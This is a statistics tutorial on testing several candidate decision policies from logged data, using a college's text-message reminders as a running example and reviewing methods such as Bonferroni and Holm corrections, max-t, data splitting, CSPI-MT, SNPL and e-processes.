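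A procedure can leave much of its allowed error rate unused and still lose little power. Geneticists test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants at once, and neighbouring variants tend to occur together. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* compares three methods that account for this correlation and finds only a modest gain in power over strict Bonferroni thresholds. If the correlation reduces a million tests to the equivalent of 500,000, the critical value falls only from 5.33 to 5.20.

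### Protection for candidates that nobody will adopt

The family-wise error rate also includes false passes by candidates that the college doesn't adopt. Suppose one list has a true gain of three points, the other four have true gains just below zero, and the estimates are independent. With Bonferroni's correction, at least one of the four unsafe lists passes in 3.9% of logs. But if the college adopts the passing list with the highest estimate, it adopts an unsafe one in only 1.5% of logs. If the best list's true gain is five points, that figure falls to 0.05%.

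Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, criticise corrections over all candidates because they provide guarantees for policies that the selection step never chooses. They tested 2,949 candidate rules for whom to text, using records from a technology company's randomised trial of text messages. A rule had to raise the share of users who stayed, and it could raise costs by at most 50%. With an allowed error of 10%, Bonferroni's method made no errors at any log size they tried, but it missed many improvements. With guaranteed bounds and about 12,000 records, Bonferroni's method and three data-splitting methods each adopted a new rule in at most 34% of runs.

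The college can't simply use this spare error allowance, because it disappears when no list is good. In that case, any false pass leads the college to adopt a bad list, so the chance of adopting a bad list equals the family-wise error rate.

Hopeless candidates also make the test stricter for the rest. If four lists truly lose three points each and the fifth's true gain is just below zero, the four practically never pass. The chance of a false pass is then 1%, although the college accepted 5%. The max-t procedure has a similar problem, because it computes its critical value as if every gain were exactly zero. Ponomarev and Semenova (2024) note in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* that such a critical value may be too conservative, and they use a smaller one computed without candidates far below the rest.

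### No proof has the same result as proof of harm

Candidate E has an estimated gain of 80 filings, but it fails just as a policy that discourages students would, and the college keeps its coin toss in both cases.

A list that truly gains two points would bring 80 extra filings a year. The power formula gives a 63% chance that such a list fails the test under Bonferroni's correction for five candidates. A college with no other good list therefore forgoes 0.63 × 80, or about 50, extra filings a year on average.

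| True gain, in points | Extra filings if adopted | Chance of passing | Filings forgone on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 3% | 19 |
| 1 | 40 | 9% | 36 |
| 2 | 80 | 37% | 50 |
| 3 | 120 | 75% | 30 |
| 4 | 160 | 95% | 8 |

The loss is greatest for gains of about two standard errors. Smaller gains cost little to miss, and the test rarely misses larger ones.

The caution also prevents some bad switches. Suppose a list truly loses one point, or 40 filings. A college that adopted any list with a positive estimate would adopt this one in 16% of logs, losing six filings on average across all logs. The corrected test reduces that average loss to almost nothing. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad switch is than a missed improvement.

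### Noise that grows with distance from the baseline

A policy that changes more decisions usually has a noisier estimated gain. Suppose that, compared with the coin toss, a guaranteed text adds ten filings per hundred students in a group of 400 and one per hundred among the other 3,600. The college considers a narrow candidate, which guarantees texts to the 400, and a wide one, which texts everybody.

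| | Narrow candidate | Wide candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True gain, in filings | 40 | 76 |
| Standard error, in filings | 12.6 | 40 |
| Gain / standard error | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Chance of passing, Bonferroni for five | 80% | 34% |

The wide candidate is almost twice as good as the narrow one, but it passes the test less than half as often. Its 3,600 extra students add 36 filings to the gain and 27 to the standard error. The test multiplies the standard error by 2.33, so it subtracts about 63 more filings and the lower bound falls. A college that picks the highest lower bound would usually choose the narrow candidate.

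Ponomarev and Semenova analyse the same trade-off between value and precision. In their formula, the lower bound of a slightly worse policy exceeds that of the best policy, on average, by

$$z\,(\text{SE}_{\text{best}}-\text{SE}_{\text{worse}})-(\text{value}_{\text{best}}-\text{value}_{\text{worse}}).$$

For the college this is 2.33 × 27.4 − 36, or about 28 filings in favour of the narrow candidate. They conclude that the best policy to implement may not be the one whose estimated value is best to report. They also prove that the advantage can be as large as the noise only when many people have treatment effects close to zero. Effects this small seem to be common. In a large American job-training experiment they reanalyse, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero at most education levels.

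Distance alone doesn't make a candidate harder to certify. If all 4,000 students benefited equally, the wide candidate would pass more easily, because the gain grows in proportion to the number of students, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Going halfway, by texting every student with a probability of 75%, wouldn't help the college, because it halves both the gain and the standard error of the wide candidate and so passes exactly as often.

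Small steps have a clear advantage when a policy relies on actions that are rare in the log, or when it makes a chain of decisions, because the weights multiply with each decision. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a paper on improving systems of cooperating agents, tests its candidates on fresh runs of the old policy and warns that the test sample must be large enough to offset the extra variance.

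In best-of-N sampling, large values of N have very uneven weights, so Schweisthal and colleagues note that their lower bounds may select a smaller N than the one with the highest estimate. They prove that this caution vanishes as the log grows, and that the rule eventually finds the best of the fixed candidates. The standard errors shrink towards zero, so any positive gain eventually exceeds its margin.

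### How much data extra candidates cost

To have an 80% chance of passing, a candidate needs a true gain of $z_{1-\alpha/K}+0.84$ standard errors. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, the necessary amount of data is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/K}+0.84}{\text{gain}}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this at α = 5%. The last column shows how many students the college would need to certify a list whose true gain is one point.

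| Candidates | Critical value | Chance of passing with a gain of two standard errors | Data for 80% power, relative to one candidate | Students needed for a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 64% | 1 | 24,700 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 37% | 1.6 | 40,100 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 21% | 2.2 | 53,200 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 10% | 2.8 | 68,300 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 3% | 3.6 | 89,600 |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes each test ten times as strict but raises the data requirement by less than a third. The tail of the normal curve falls off roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so making it K times smaller requires $z^2$ to grow by only about 2 ln K. The data requirement therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of K, and a million candidates would need only about six times as much data as one.

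Lazzeroni (2010) expresses the penalty for running many tests as a loss of power, a larger minimum detectable effect or a larger required sample. With five candidates instead of one, the college can keep its log and accept a lower chance of success, look only for gains that are at least 27% larger, or collect 1.6 times as much data.

Needing 1.6 times as much data is a serious burden when the gain is small, because even a single list then needs a lot of data. With 4,000 students a year, the college would need six years of logs to certify a one-point gain for a single list, ten years for five lists and 22 years for a thousand. If the list gained four points, the college could certify it with 80% power from one year's log, even if it was one of twenty candidates.

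The genetics paper likewise reports that Bonferroni's correction may miss few effects with tens of thousands of participants but becomes overly conservative in smaller studies, such as those of rare diseases. A gain of six standard errors passes 98% of the time with 1,000 candidates and almost always with one. A gain of three standard errors passes 19% of the time with 1,000 candidates and 91% of the time with one.

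Cho and colleagues tried Bonferroni's correction with different numbers of candidates in one of their *SNPL* simulations. The candidates were cutoffs on five scores, and each log had 1,000 records. When the number of candidates rose from 500 to 2,500, the share of runs in which the procedure adopted a new policy fell from 63% to 54%, and the average gain fell from 0.050 to 0.036. These drops are noticeable but moderate, as we would expect if the correction's effect grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

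Adding candidates can also raise the chance of finding at least one improvement. MDRC's *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes* points out that a correction lowers the power of each individual test but need not lower power under other definitions. Suppose all five lists truly gain one point and their estimates are independent. Each list passes Bonferroni's test in only 9% of logs, but at least one passes in 38%, compared with 26% for a single list tested without correction. If only one of the five is better, the college finds it in just 9% of logs. Adding a candidate therefore makes sense if it has a realistic chance of being an improvement.

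### The 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues measured both kinds of caution when they tested their method on three tasks. In the first, a program had to cross a four-by-four grid. The second was Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Jiang and Li also used. The third was to choose advertisements for visitors to a website, using data from a large company. The bar was the estimated performance of the initial policy, and the error level was 5%.

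The experiments used a fifth of the records to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. They tried three lower bounds: a guaranteed one, the t-test and the BCa bootstrap. Another version repeated the search as new records came in and adopted each improvement it found.

With 50 recorded runs on Mountain Car, the guaranteed bound never led to a change of policy. It produced improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 if the search limited how far a candidate could move from the initial policy. In the repeated version, the bootstrap produced improvements with as few as 50 runs. With 5,000 runs, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

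The observed error rates were far below the 5% allowed. In Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% of tests wrongly declared a policy safe, whichever bound they used. The other two tasks had no errors. The advertising result is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only ten trials. A procedure with a 5% error rate would make no errors in ten trials 60% of the time.

Each round tested a single candidate, so none of this caution came from correcting for multiple candidates. The bounds caused the differences in how much data was needed. They alone probably don't explain the low error rates, since even the bootstrap stayed below 0.6%, though it erred about 5% of the time on the simulated gamma data. A test reaches its full error rate only when a candidate is almost exactly as good as the bar, and a search rarely produces such a candidate in tasks with plenty of room for improvement.

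Thomas and colleagues deliberately relied on this slack in their repeated version, which tested new candidates partly on records that had already influenced the search. Reusing those records breaks the guarantee after the first change of policy, but they expected the guaranteed bound to be so cautious that this would hardly matter.

### Simulate your own case

An organisation can measure how conservative its procedure is by running it on artificial logs for which it knows the right answer. The college would do this as follows.

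1. Keep the real students and their details, and use the log to estimate each student's chance of filing without a text.
2. Choose how much a text helps each student. This fixes the true gain of every candidate.
3. Toss new coins, draw new outcomes and run the whole procedure, including the choice among the candidates that pass.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, then try other assumptions about the effect of the texts.

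In each case, the analyst records how often the procedure adopts an unsafe policy, how often it adopts a better one, and the average true gain, counting a decision to keep the baseline as zero. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same three measures, which it calls mistake rate, improvement rate and value gain, while varying the noise level and the distance between the baseline and the best policy. It uses 100 runs per setting, which gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate can easily be 2% or 9%. With 2,000 runs, it will usually be between 4% and 6%.

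For the college's five lists, with independent estimates and Bonferroni's correction, the results would look like this.

| True gains, in points | Adopts an unsafe list | Adopts a better list | Average gain | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five just below zero | 4.9% | – | 0 | 0 |
| One list +2, four lists −1 | 0.2% | 37% | 0.74 | 2 |
| All five +1 | – | 38% | 0.38 | 1 |

The top row is for judging the test itself. If the error rate there is far below α, the bounds are too wide or the correction ignores overlap. The analyst can tell which by replacing one part at a time, for instance the guaranteed bound with the normal approximation, and rerunning the simulation. If the error rate is close to α but the procedure seldom adopts a better list in the other rows, the tests are working as designed, and the log is too small or too noisy to detect gains of that size.

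The test errs in 4.9% of logs when all the lists are just below zero, so its 0.2% error rate in the second row doesn't mean that it is too strict. Simulations therefore need a case in which the baseline is the best policy. In Cho and colleagues' *CSPI-MT* simulation of such a case, the error rates of all the safety tests stayed below the allowed level.

A simulation can also show whether the log is large enough to test several candidates. Sawarni and colleagues compared testing up to five candidates with testing only the policy with the highest estimated value. Testing the single policy worked better with 500 records or fewer, but with 1,000 or more, testing up to five found improvements more often and produced a larger average gain.

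The results are reliable only if the artificial logs are realistic. If a rare action had no good outcomes in the real log, a simulation built from that log will probably have none either, and the error rate will look lower than it is. The analyst should add some cases that are harder than anything in the log, such as a few very large weights or a rare action that works much better than it seems.

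## Get more power under the same guarantee

If a procedure errs about as often as α allows and still misses most improvements, tighter bounds can't help. The analyst can instead raise the chance of finding a better policy, mainly by testing fewer candidates or designing ones that are easier to certify. Both require a guess about which policies are promising. If that guess comes from the logged outcomes, the analyst needs a way to keep it from inflating the error rate.

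### Choose on one part of the log and test on the rest

The simplest way is *data splitting*, which Thomas and colleagues used in their 2015 algorithm. It has four steps when applied to gains over a baseline.

1. Put a random fifth of the records in a training part and the rest in a test part.
2. Use the training part to estimate each candidate's gain and to predict the lower bound that the test part will give. The prediction combines the spread seen in the training part with the number of records in the test part.
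3. Pick the candidate with the highest estimate among those whose predicted bound is above zero. If there are none, pick the one with the highest predicted bound.
4. Test this one candidate on the test part at the full α. If it fails, keep the baseline.

The outcomes in the test part don't influence the choice of candidate, so the test is as valid as if the analyst had fixed the candidate in advance. It passes an unsafe candidate in at most 5% of logs, however many candidates the search covered. The analyst doesn't need a list of candidates and can let a learning algorithm search freely.

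If the log has several rows per person, the analyst should split it by person. Otherwise one person's habits could influence both the choice of policy and the test. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) kept all of a user's visits in the same file for the advertising systems they describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*.

Splitting the log would make both the college's choice of list and its test noisier. Suppose one of its five original lists gains two points, the other four lose one point each, and the estimates are independent. If the college uses 800 students to choose a list, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the good list ranks first in only 60% of logs. In the other 40%, the college uses its only test on a harmful list. On the remaining 3,200 students, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the good list passes 56% of the time. The college therefore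 adopts it in 34% of logs. With an even split, the good list would rank first in 82% of logs but pass only 41% of the time, so the college would adopt it in 33% of logs.

The table compares this with testing every candidate on the whole log at α = 5%.

| Candidates | Bonferroni, whole log | Max-t, whole log | Split, one fifth to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 unrelated lists, one at +2 points and the rest at −1 | 37% | 37% | 34% |
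| 100 unrelated lists, one at +2 and the rest at −1 | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 neighbouring cutoffs, all at +2, correlation 0.9 | 30% | 67% | 56% |

With unrelated lists, the split has slightly less power than Bonferroni's correction, even with a hundred candidates. Bonferroni's critical value rises slowly with the number of candidates, while picking the one good list from a small sample becomes much harder. With neighbouring cutoffs, the split does well because any pick is good, but max-t does better because it accounts for the overlap and uses every record. A split makes most sense when nobody can specify the candidates in advance.

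Thomas and colleagues warn that when records are few, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks certain to pass and then fails. They therefore also tried searching only among mixtures of a new policy and the initial one. If the two have equal weight and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. A small weight on the new policy prevents overfitting but rules out large gains, so the algorithm chooses the weight by repeatedly training on most of the training data and checking the result on the rest. On Mountain Car, this more than halved the number of runs the guaranteed bound needed.

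The analyst may draw the split only once. A college that redraws it until some list passes is running many tests and reporting one.

### Take several candidates into the test

If only one candidate is selected for testing, the test can be wasted on a poor choice. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho and colleagues still use one fifth of the data for selection and four fifths for testing, but they select several candidates and test them together.

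Candidates A to E show why the choice is hard. Suppose the estimates on a random fifth of the students happen to match those from the whole log. The analyst can then predict how each candidate will do on the other 3,200 students.

| Candidate | Estimated gain, in points | Predicted gain / standard error | Predicted chance of passing alone | Gain × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2.24 | 72% | 0.36 |
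| B | 0.90 | 2.01 | 64% | 0.58 |
| C | 1.50 | 1.68 | 51% | 0.77 |
| D | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 0.09 |
| E | 2.00 | 1.43 | 42% | 0.83 |

The rule from 2015 picks C, which has the highest estimate among the three candidates predicted to pass. Cho and colleagues' method for a single candidate, CSPI, maximises the estimated gain multiplied by the chance of passing, and picks E. An analyst who only wanted to pass the test would pick A. All three choices could easily change with a different random fifth of the students. E's estimate, for example, has a standard error of 2.8 points on 800 students, so E could easily come last.

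CSPI-MT builds a short list as follows.

1. Start with the candidate that has the highest predicted chance of passing.
2. Go through the candidates with larger estimated gains, beginning with those most correlated with the first one. Add each one if every candidate on the list is still predicted to pass after the correction for their number.
3. Test the listed candidates on the large part with the max-t procedure.
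4. Re-estimate the gains of those that pass on the whole log, and adopt the one with the highest estimate.

The last step may reuse the small part because any choice among the passing candidates is safe. Step 2 is a shortcut that avoids checking every combination, which would take time exponential in the number of candidates.

The college would start with A and add B, because both are still predicted to pass at a joint critical value of about 1.95. It would leave out C and E, which are predicted to fail. If the large part gives the same estimates, A and B pass, and the college adopts B. CSPI would have tested E and kept the coin toss. But Holm's procedure also certified A and B, without a split, so the college gains nothing from CSPI-MT here. CSPI-MT is meant for longer lists, especially cutoffs on one score. Ten neighbouring cutoffs with correlations of 0.9 need a joint critical value of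 only about 2.1, compared with 2.6 under Bonferroni's correction.

Cho and colleagues tested their methods on three simulated populations with scores spread evenly from −2 to 2.

| Simulation | Effect of treatment | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to the person's score | Treat nobody |
| 2 | +4 for the top eighth, −2 for the bottom eighth, zero for everyone else | Treat everybody |
| 3 | −0.25 for everyone | Treat nobody |

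They also used a French experiment that gave 33,797 unemployed people either publicly run job counselling or a privately run programme. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. The baseline policy gave everyone the private programme, and each candidate policy moved people above some age to the public one. They drew artificial logs of 25,000 people from these data and had to estimate the true gains.

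At the 5% level, the doubly robust tests, CSPI and CSPI-MT, had pass rates more than double those of a t-test in the first two simulations and about 50% higher on the jobs data. At 1%, the strictest level in the study, their average improvement was at least four times that of the 2015 split with a t-test. CSPI achieved this while testing only one cutoff, so most of the advantage probably comes from the doubly robust estimate and the better selection rule. Testing several cutoffs helped most in the second simulation, where every cutoff between −1.5 and 1.5 has the same true gain, but the higher ones change more decisions and so have noisier estimates. A method that tests only one cutoff can easily pick a needlessly noisy one.

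The guaranteed version of the split passed no cutoffs. Its margin on the jobs data was nearly ten percentage points at the 5% level, so a cutoff could pass only if its estimated increase in re-employment was at least that large.

In the third simulation, picking the highest estimate did harm in more than 80% of logs, while all the tests stayed within their error levels. The paper's text gives the size of these logs as 12,000 records, but a figure caption gives 2,000. The difference matters to anyone with a small log because CSPI and CSPI-MT rely on the normal approximation, so correct error rates at 2,000 records would be much stronger evidence for them than at 12,000.

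### Use the whole log twice, with added noise

In *SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning), Cho and colleagues use every record both to choose candidates and to test them, instead of splitting the data. Normally this is unsafe because records that favor a candidate by chance help it both reach the shortlist and pass the test. SNPL adds random noise to the choice so that no single record has much influence on it.

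The method also handles several outcomes. The user chooses a *goal outcome* to maximise and *guardrail outcomes*, like Spotify's guardrail metrics, each with a tolerated percentage loss. The goal can also be a guardrail, which ensures it doesn't get worse.

1. For each candidate, compute a lower bound for every guardrail and keep the smallest.
2. Add random noise to this number. If the result is above a threshold that is itself zero plus noise, put the candidate on the shortlist. Stop when the shortlist has, say, ten candidates.
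3. Compute new joint lower bounds for the shortlist at a slightly stricter error level.
4. Among the candidates whose bounds are all above zero, adopt the one with the best estimated goal outcome. If there are none, keep the baseline.

The selection is *ε-stable* if replacing any one record changes the probability of any possible shortlist by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The idea comes from privacy research, where it limits what a published result can reveal about one person. Here it limits how much the shortlist can reveal about chance variation in the log. If ε is small enough, the joint bounds are almost as reliable as for a shortlist chosen from separate data.

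The correction for using the data twice is small. In their experiments, Cho and colleagues set ε to 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of records. At an error level of 10%, the bounds for the shortlist then have to use a level of about 8.1%. In return, the analyst corrects for ten candidates instead of thousands. In the text-message study, which had 2,949 candidates and two guardrails, this lowers the critical value from about 4.1 under Bonferroni's correction to about 2.6. (Neither method needed to correct for the number of guardrails, since a policy must meet both. Leaving that correction out would lower Bonferroni's value to 4.0.)

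The company's experiment covered about 1.2 million users. Cho and colleagues used most of these records to construct the candidates and kept about 13,000 for choosing and testing, from which they drew artificial logs of various sizes. With guaranteed bounds and 8,000 records, SNPL adopted a new policy about 300% more often than the best alternative. With 12,000 records, it did so in 99% of runs, compared with at most 34% for the other methods, and its average gain was 150% larger. With the normal approximation, SNPL's advantage was smaller, with about 50% more adoptions at 1,000 records. At 4,000 records, Bonferroni's correction had the larger average gain.

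SNPL never adopted a policy that broke a guardrail. Splitting with the normal approximation was less reliable in small logs. When the log had 500 records or fewer and three quarters of them went to choosing the policy, leaving at most 125 for the test, up to 44% of the adopted policies broke a guardrail.

These results look less impressive given how much noise the method adds. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1, but by the paper's formula, the noise on each candidate's bound has an average size of more than 200 for a log of 1,000 records with the normal approximation. For a log of 12,000 with guaranteed bounds, it is about 30. Unless the study used less noise than the formula requires, the shortlist was therefore close to a random draw. Cho and colleagues hint at this when they write that Bonferroni's correction can select among all candidates "rather than a random subset".

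A nearly random shortlist works if many of the candidates are good, and these candidates came from models trained on over a million other records. An analyst could instead draw ten candidates at random before looking at the outcomes, without adding noise or using a stricter error level. A list based on staff judgement would probably be even better.

SNPL did badly in the simulations with cutoffs on five scores, where the effects were larger relative to the noise than in the text-message study.

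| Method | New policy adopted, 500 candidates | Average gain | New policy adopted, 2,500 candidates | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 63% | 0.050 | 54% | 0.036 |
| Split, 25% to choose | 47% | 0.046 | 51% | 0.051 |
| Split, 50% to choose | 40% | 0.038 | 40% | 0.040 |
| Split, 75% to choose | 21% | 0.017 | 21% | 0.018 |
| SNPL | 19% | 0.021 | 20% | 0.024 |

The number of candidates hardly affects the results for splitting, since the small differences between the columns are within simulation error. Bonferroni's correction does best with 500 candidates. With 2,500, it still adopts a new policy about as often as the best split, but its average gain is smaller.

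### Design a policy that is easier to certify

An analyst can also choose a candidate policy that is easier to test. Bastani and colleagues (2025) call this *inference-aware policy optimization*. They look for policies with the best trade-off between the expected gain and the expected ratio of gain to standard error.

Their main result is a rule for how far to move each person's chance of treatment away from the logging policy. To get the highest ratio, the change should be proportional to

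$$\frac{\text{effect of the treatment on this person}}{\text{variance of the estimate of that effect}}.$$

The changes grow in this proportion until someone's chance reaches zero or one. The analyst can get a larger gain, but a lower ratio, by letting the changes for everyone else keep growing.

In the college example with the narrow and wide candidates, a text helps 400 of the students ten times as much as it helps the other 3,600. The noise per student is about the same in both groups, so the new policy should raise the chance of a text ten times as much for the 400 as for the rest. Their chance goes from 50% to 100%, and the others' goes from 50% to 55%.

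| Chance of a text for the other 3,600 | True gain, in filings | Standard error, in filings | Chance of passing, Bonferroni for five | Filings gained on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (narrow candidate) | 40 | 12.6 | 80% | 32 |
| 55% | 44 | 13.2 | 84% | 36 |
| 62.5% | 49 | 15.8 | 78% | 38 |
| 70% | 54 | 19.8 | 67% | 36 |
| 100% (wide candidate) | 76 | 40 | 34% | 25 |

The policy with a 55% chance gains more than the narrow candidate and passes more often. At 62.5%, the college gives up a little certainty for a larger gain, and the average result is better than with either original candidate.

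If nobody's chance of treatment has to stop at zero or one before the others', the highest achievable ratio has a simple form. Bastani and colleagues give it as

$$\sqrt{\sum_n \frac{(\text{effect on person } n)^2}{\text{variance for person } n}}.$$

The analyst can use this number to check whether they could certify any policy from a log. For the college, it is 3.3. Adding people to the log never lowers this number, but it can lower the ratio for the policy that treats everyone who benefits, if the new people respond weakly and add more noise than gain.

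Nobody knows the true effects, so the analyst has to predict them from a training split of the log or from an earlier log, then test the chosen policy on separate records. Poor predictions make the policy less effective but don't affect the guarantee.

Bastani and colleagues tried this on data from an experiment in which a pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. They trained a model on 474,667 patients and tested policies on 203,429 others. The model predicted that sending each patient the most promising message would raise the vaccination rate by 20% over random assignment. On the test data, the estimated increase was only 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. An inference-aware policy had a similar estimated increase that was significant at the 95% level. It gave about half of the patients a single fixed message and chose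 at random among several for the rest. Another policy, which chose at random for everyone, had half the estimated increase, but it was significant at the 99% level.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Many policies along the trade-off were evaluated on the test data, and the two highlighted policies appear to be among those that did well there, so their significance levels don't account for the search over policies. All the policies also assigned almost no patients to the no-message group, so part of the gain over random assignment may come from texting more people, which needs no personalisation.

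In a simulation based on refugee resettlement, Bastani and colleagues varied how much a good match between refugee and location could raise employment. When location made no difference, no policy showed a significant improvement, which is the correct result. When location made a small difference, their method found improvements significant at the 99% level, while choosing the location with the best predicted outcome for each refugee did not reach significance at the 95% level. The method also respected limits on how many refugees each location could take.

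Policies of this kind usually leave some decisions to chance, which may be hard to defend to the people affected. The college would have to explain why one of two identical students got a text and the other didn't. But the next log will also contain records of both actions, so it will be useful for testing further changes.

### Collect more data only until the answer is clear

Sometimes an organisation can add to its log. If the college checks its p-values after every new batch of records and stops as soon as one falls below 5%, it runs many tests but reports only the last. With ten equally spaced checks, a candidate with zero gain passes at some point in about 17% of cases.

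An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that allows such checks. Farzaneh and Simeone describe it as a bettor's money. Suppose a bettor starts with one dollar and bets that the grades list is better than the coin toss. Each student who files either matches the list's decision or doesn't. If the list is no better than the coin toss, a match is at most as likely as a mismatch. The bettor's money grows by 5% with each match and shrinks by 5% with each mismatch.

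If the list has no gain, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the probability that the starting dollar *ever* grows to 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). The college can therefore check after every student and pass the list as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars. To test five candidates with Bonferroni's correction, it would pass a candidate only when that candidate's bet reached 100 dollars.

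The size of the bet affects only the speed of the test. A large bet makes money quickly if the list is much better but loses it quickly otherwise, and good methods adjust the bet size based on the results so far. The college must set each bet before seeing the next outcome.

A test that lets you stop at any time requires stronger evidence. The grades list had 840 matches and 760 mismatches, which turns one dollar into 7.40, so the list fails, although it passed the ordinary test with a p-value of 2.3%. Even with the ideal bet, the money reaches 20 dollars only when the estimated gain is about 2.45 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.645 for a single planned test. If matches kept coming at the same rate, the list would pass after roughly 6,000 students, or 9,200 with the correction for five.

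*Adaptive Learn then Test*, which Farzaneh and Simeone credit to Zecchin and colleagues (2024), also lets the evidence decide what to test next.

1. Choose one or more candidates to evaluate in this round.
2. Collect new data on them and update their e-processes.
3. Convert each e-process into a p-value by dividing one by the highest amount of money so far.
4. Apply Bonferroni's or Holm's procedure. Stop if enough candidates pass or the budget runs out; otherwise start another round.

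In step 1, the analyst usually picks the candidate with the most money among those that haven't passed yet, but sometimes picks at random so that a good candidate with an unlucky start gets another chance. The guarantee holds for any way of picking.

Farzaneh and Simeone tested 20 settings for software that schedules data traffic in a simulated wireless network, looking for settings that kept the average delay below ten milliseconds. Each round ran one setting once, up to a limit of 2,000 rounds. With a family-wise error level of 10%, an adaptive version that picked settings at random a quarter of the time needed about 335 rounds to find half as many good settings as purely random testing found in all 2,000. Comparing 335 with 2,000 overstates the number of rounds saved, because random testing must also have found that many before round 2,000. But the adaptive versions were ahead of random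 testing throughout.

Choosing which candidate to test next is valuable when each evaluation costs money and gives information about only one candidate, as with prompts for a language model. It is less useful to the college, where every new coin toss gives information about all the candidates at once, so the college would benefit only from stopping early. Testing also raises an ethical problem if an organisation has to put a candidate into use to evaluate it, because real people then bear the consequences of the bad ones.

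### Which method suits which search

The best method depends mainly on how many candidates there are, where they come from and how noisy the log is.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Up to about 20 candidates listed in advance | Holm's procedure on the whole log |
| Dozens or hundreds of overlapping candidates, thousands of records | Max-t on the whole log, or CSPI-MT if many candidates look hopeless |
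| Thousands of candidates, moderate noise | A split with a fifth or a quarter of the log for the choice |
| Thousands of candidates, heavy noise, many of them probably good | A shortlist of about ten, drawn up without looking at the outcomes |
| A learning algorithm that searches without a list | A split, with a policy designed for its later test |
| New data available at a cost | Adaptive Learn then Test |

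When the log is split, the test part has to be large enough for its bound to be reliable, and 125 records were too few in the text-message study. Testing one candidate is also better than testing several when the log is small. In Sawarni and colleagues' comparison, testing several became better somewhere between 500 and 1,000 records. As with the correction, the organisation has to choose its method before it sees the outcomes.

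For a college with five candidates and 4,000 students, a more precise estimate adds more power than a more elaborate search. The outcome model described earlier cuts the standard error of candidate A from 0.20 to 0.155 points. Plain weighting would need a log of about 6,700 students to match that precision.

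## Check the conditions the guarantee depends on

Correcting for the number of candidates protects against mistaking chance differences for real gains, but it assumes each candidate's p-value is valid. If the estimated gains are biased, a stricter significance threshold hardly helps, and a larger log makes the problem worse because the margin of error shrinks while the bias stays the same.

### A hidden cause of both the action and the outcome

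Suppose the college's staff had chosen whom to text by judgement instead of tossing a coin. The staff are in regular contact with half of the students, but the log doesn't record which ones. These students file 60% of the time and the others 20%, whether or not they get a text. The staff text 70% of the students they are in contact with and 30% of the rest.

In this log, as in the one from the coin toss, half of the students got a text and 40% filed. But 48% of the texted students filed, compared with 32% of the others, because more of the texted students were in contact with the staff.

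Any candidate that guarantees a text to 1,000 typical students and changes nothing for the rest has a true gain of zero. In an average log, 240 of the 500 texted students in its group filed, compared with 160 of the 500 who weren't texted. The estimated gain is therefore 80 / 4,000, or two points, with a standard error of half a point. Such a candidate passes Bonferroni's test for five candidates in about 95% of logs, and the test for 1,000 candidates in more than half. With four times as many students, its average estimate would be eight standard errors above zero instead of four.

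Candidates that reassign texts are less exposed to this error than those that add texts. If the staff know as many students with low grades as with high grades, switching to the grades list removes as many texts from students they know as it adds, and the errors cancel.

The analyst can look for a hidden cause by comparing the groups on something the action can't have affected, such as whether the students filed the *previous* year. If the texted students had a higher filing rate that year, the groups differed from the start. Finding no difference is only partly reassuring, because some hidden causes wouldn't have affected the previous year's filing. The best remedy is to assign the action at random in at least some cases. If the college had flipped a coin for one student in five to decide whether to send a text, it could have used those 800 students and ignored the rest.

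Even without randomisation, the analyst can work out how large a hidden difference between texted and untexted students would explain the result. In candidate B's group, the filing rate was 11 points higher among texted students. If the staff had chosen whom to text, a hidden difference of 11 points would explain the whole gain, and a difference of less than a tenth of a point would make B fail Holm's procedure.

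Hidden causes are a serious problem in medicine, where doctors treat sicker patients more heavily. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a program on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). When critics rebuilt the analysis with part of the data, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for this policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and those are the healthiest. They argued that their program doesn't benefit from this error because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

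If a method ranks giving no treatment above ordinary care for a deadly illness, it hasn't fully adjusted for how ill the patients were. The program's own score came from the same kind of estimate, so it may be wrong for the same reason. Scoring a policy that everyone knows to be bad is an easy test to run on any log.

### Actions the log rarely or never contains

Suppose the college's log came from an older policy that never texted the 400 evening students. The current policy, which is the baseline, texts them all, and a candidate would text none of them. Suppose also that texts make no difference, so 40% of the evening students file either way. The log then contains 160 filings by evening students, all without a text. The weighted estimate counts all 160 for the candidate and none for the baseline. The candidate therefore appears to gain four points, and a longer log would not remove this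 error.

If only the candidate takes the missing action, the error instead makes the candidate look worse than it is. The test is then less powerful but still safe, as long as outcomes can't be negative.
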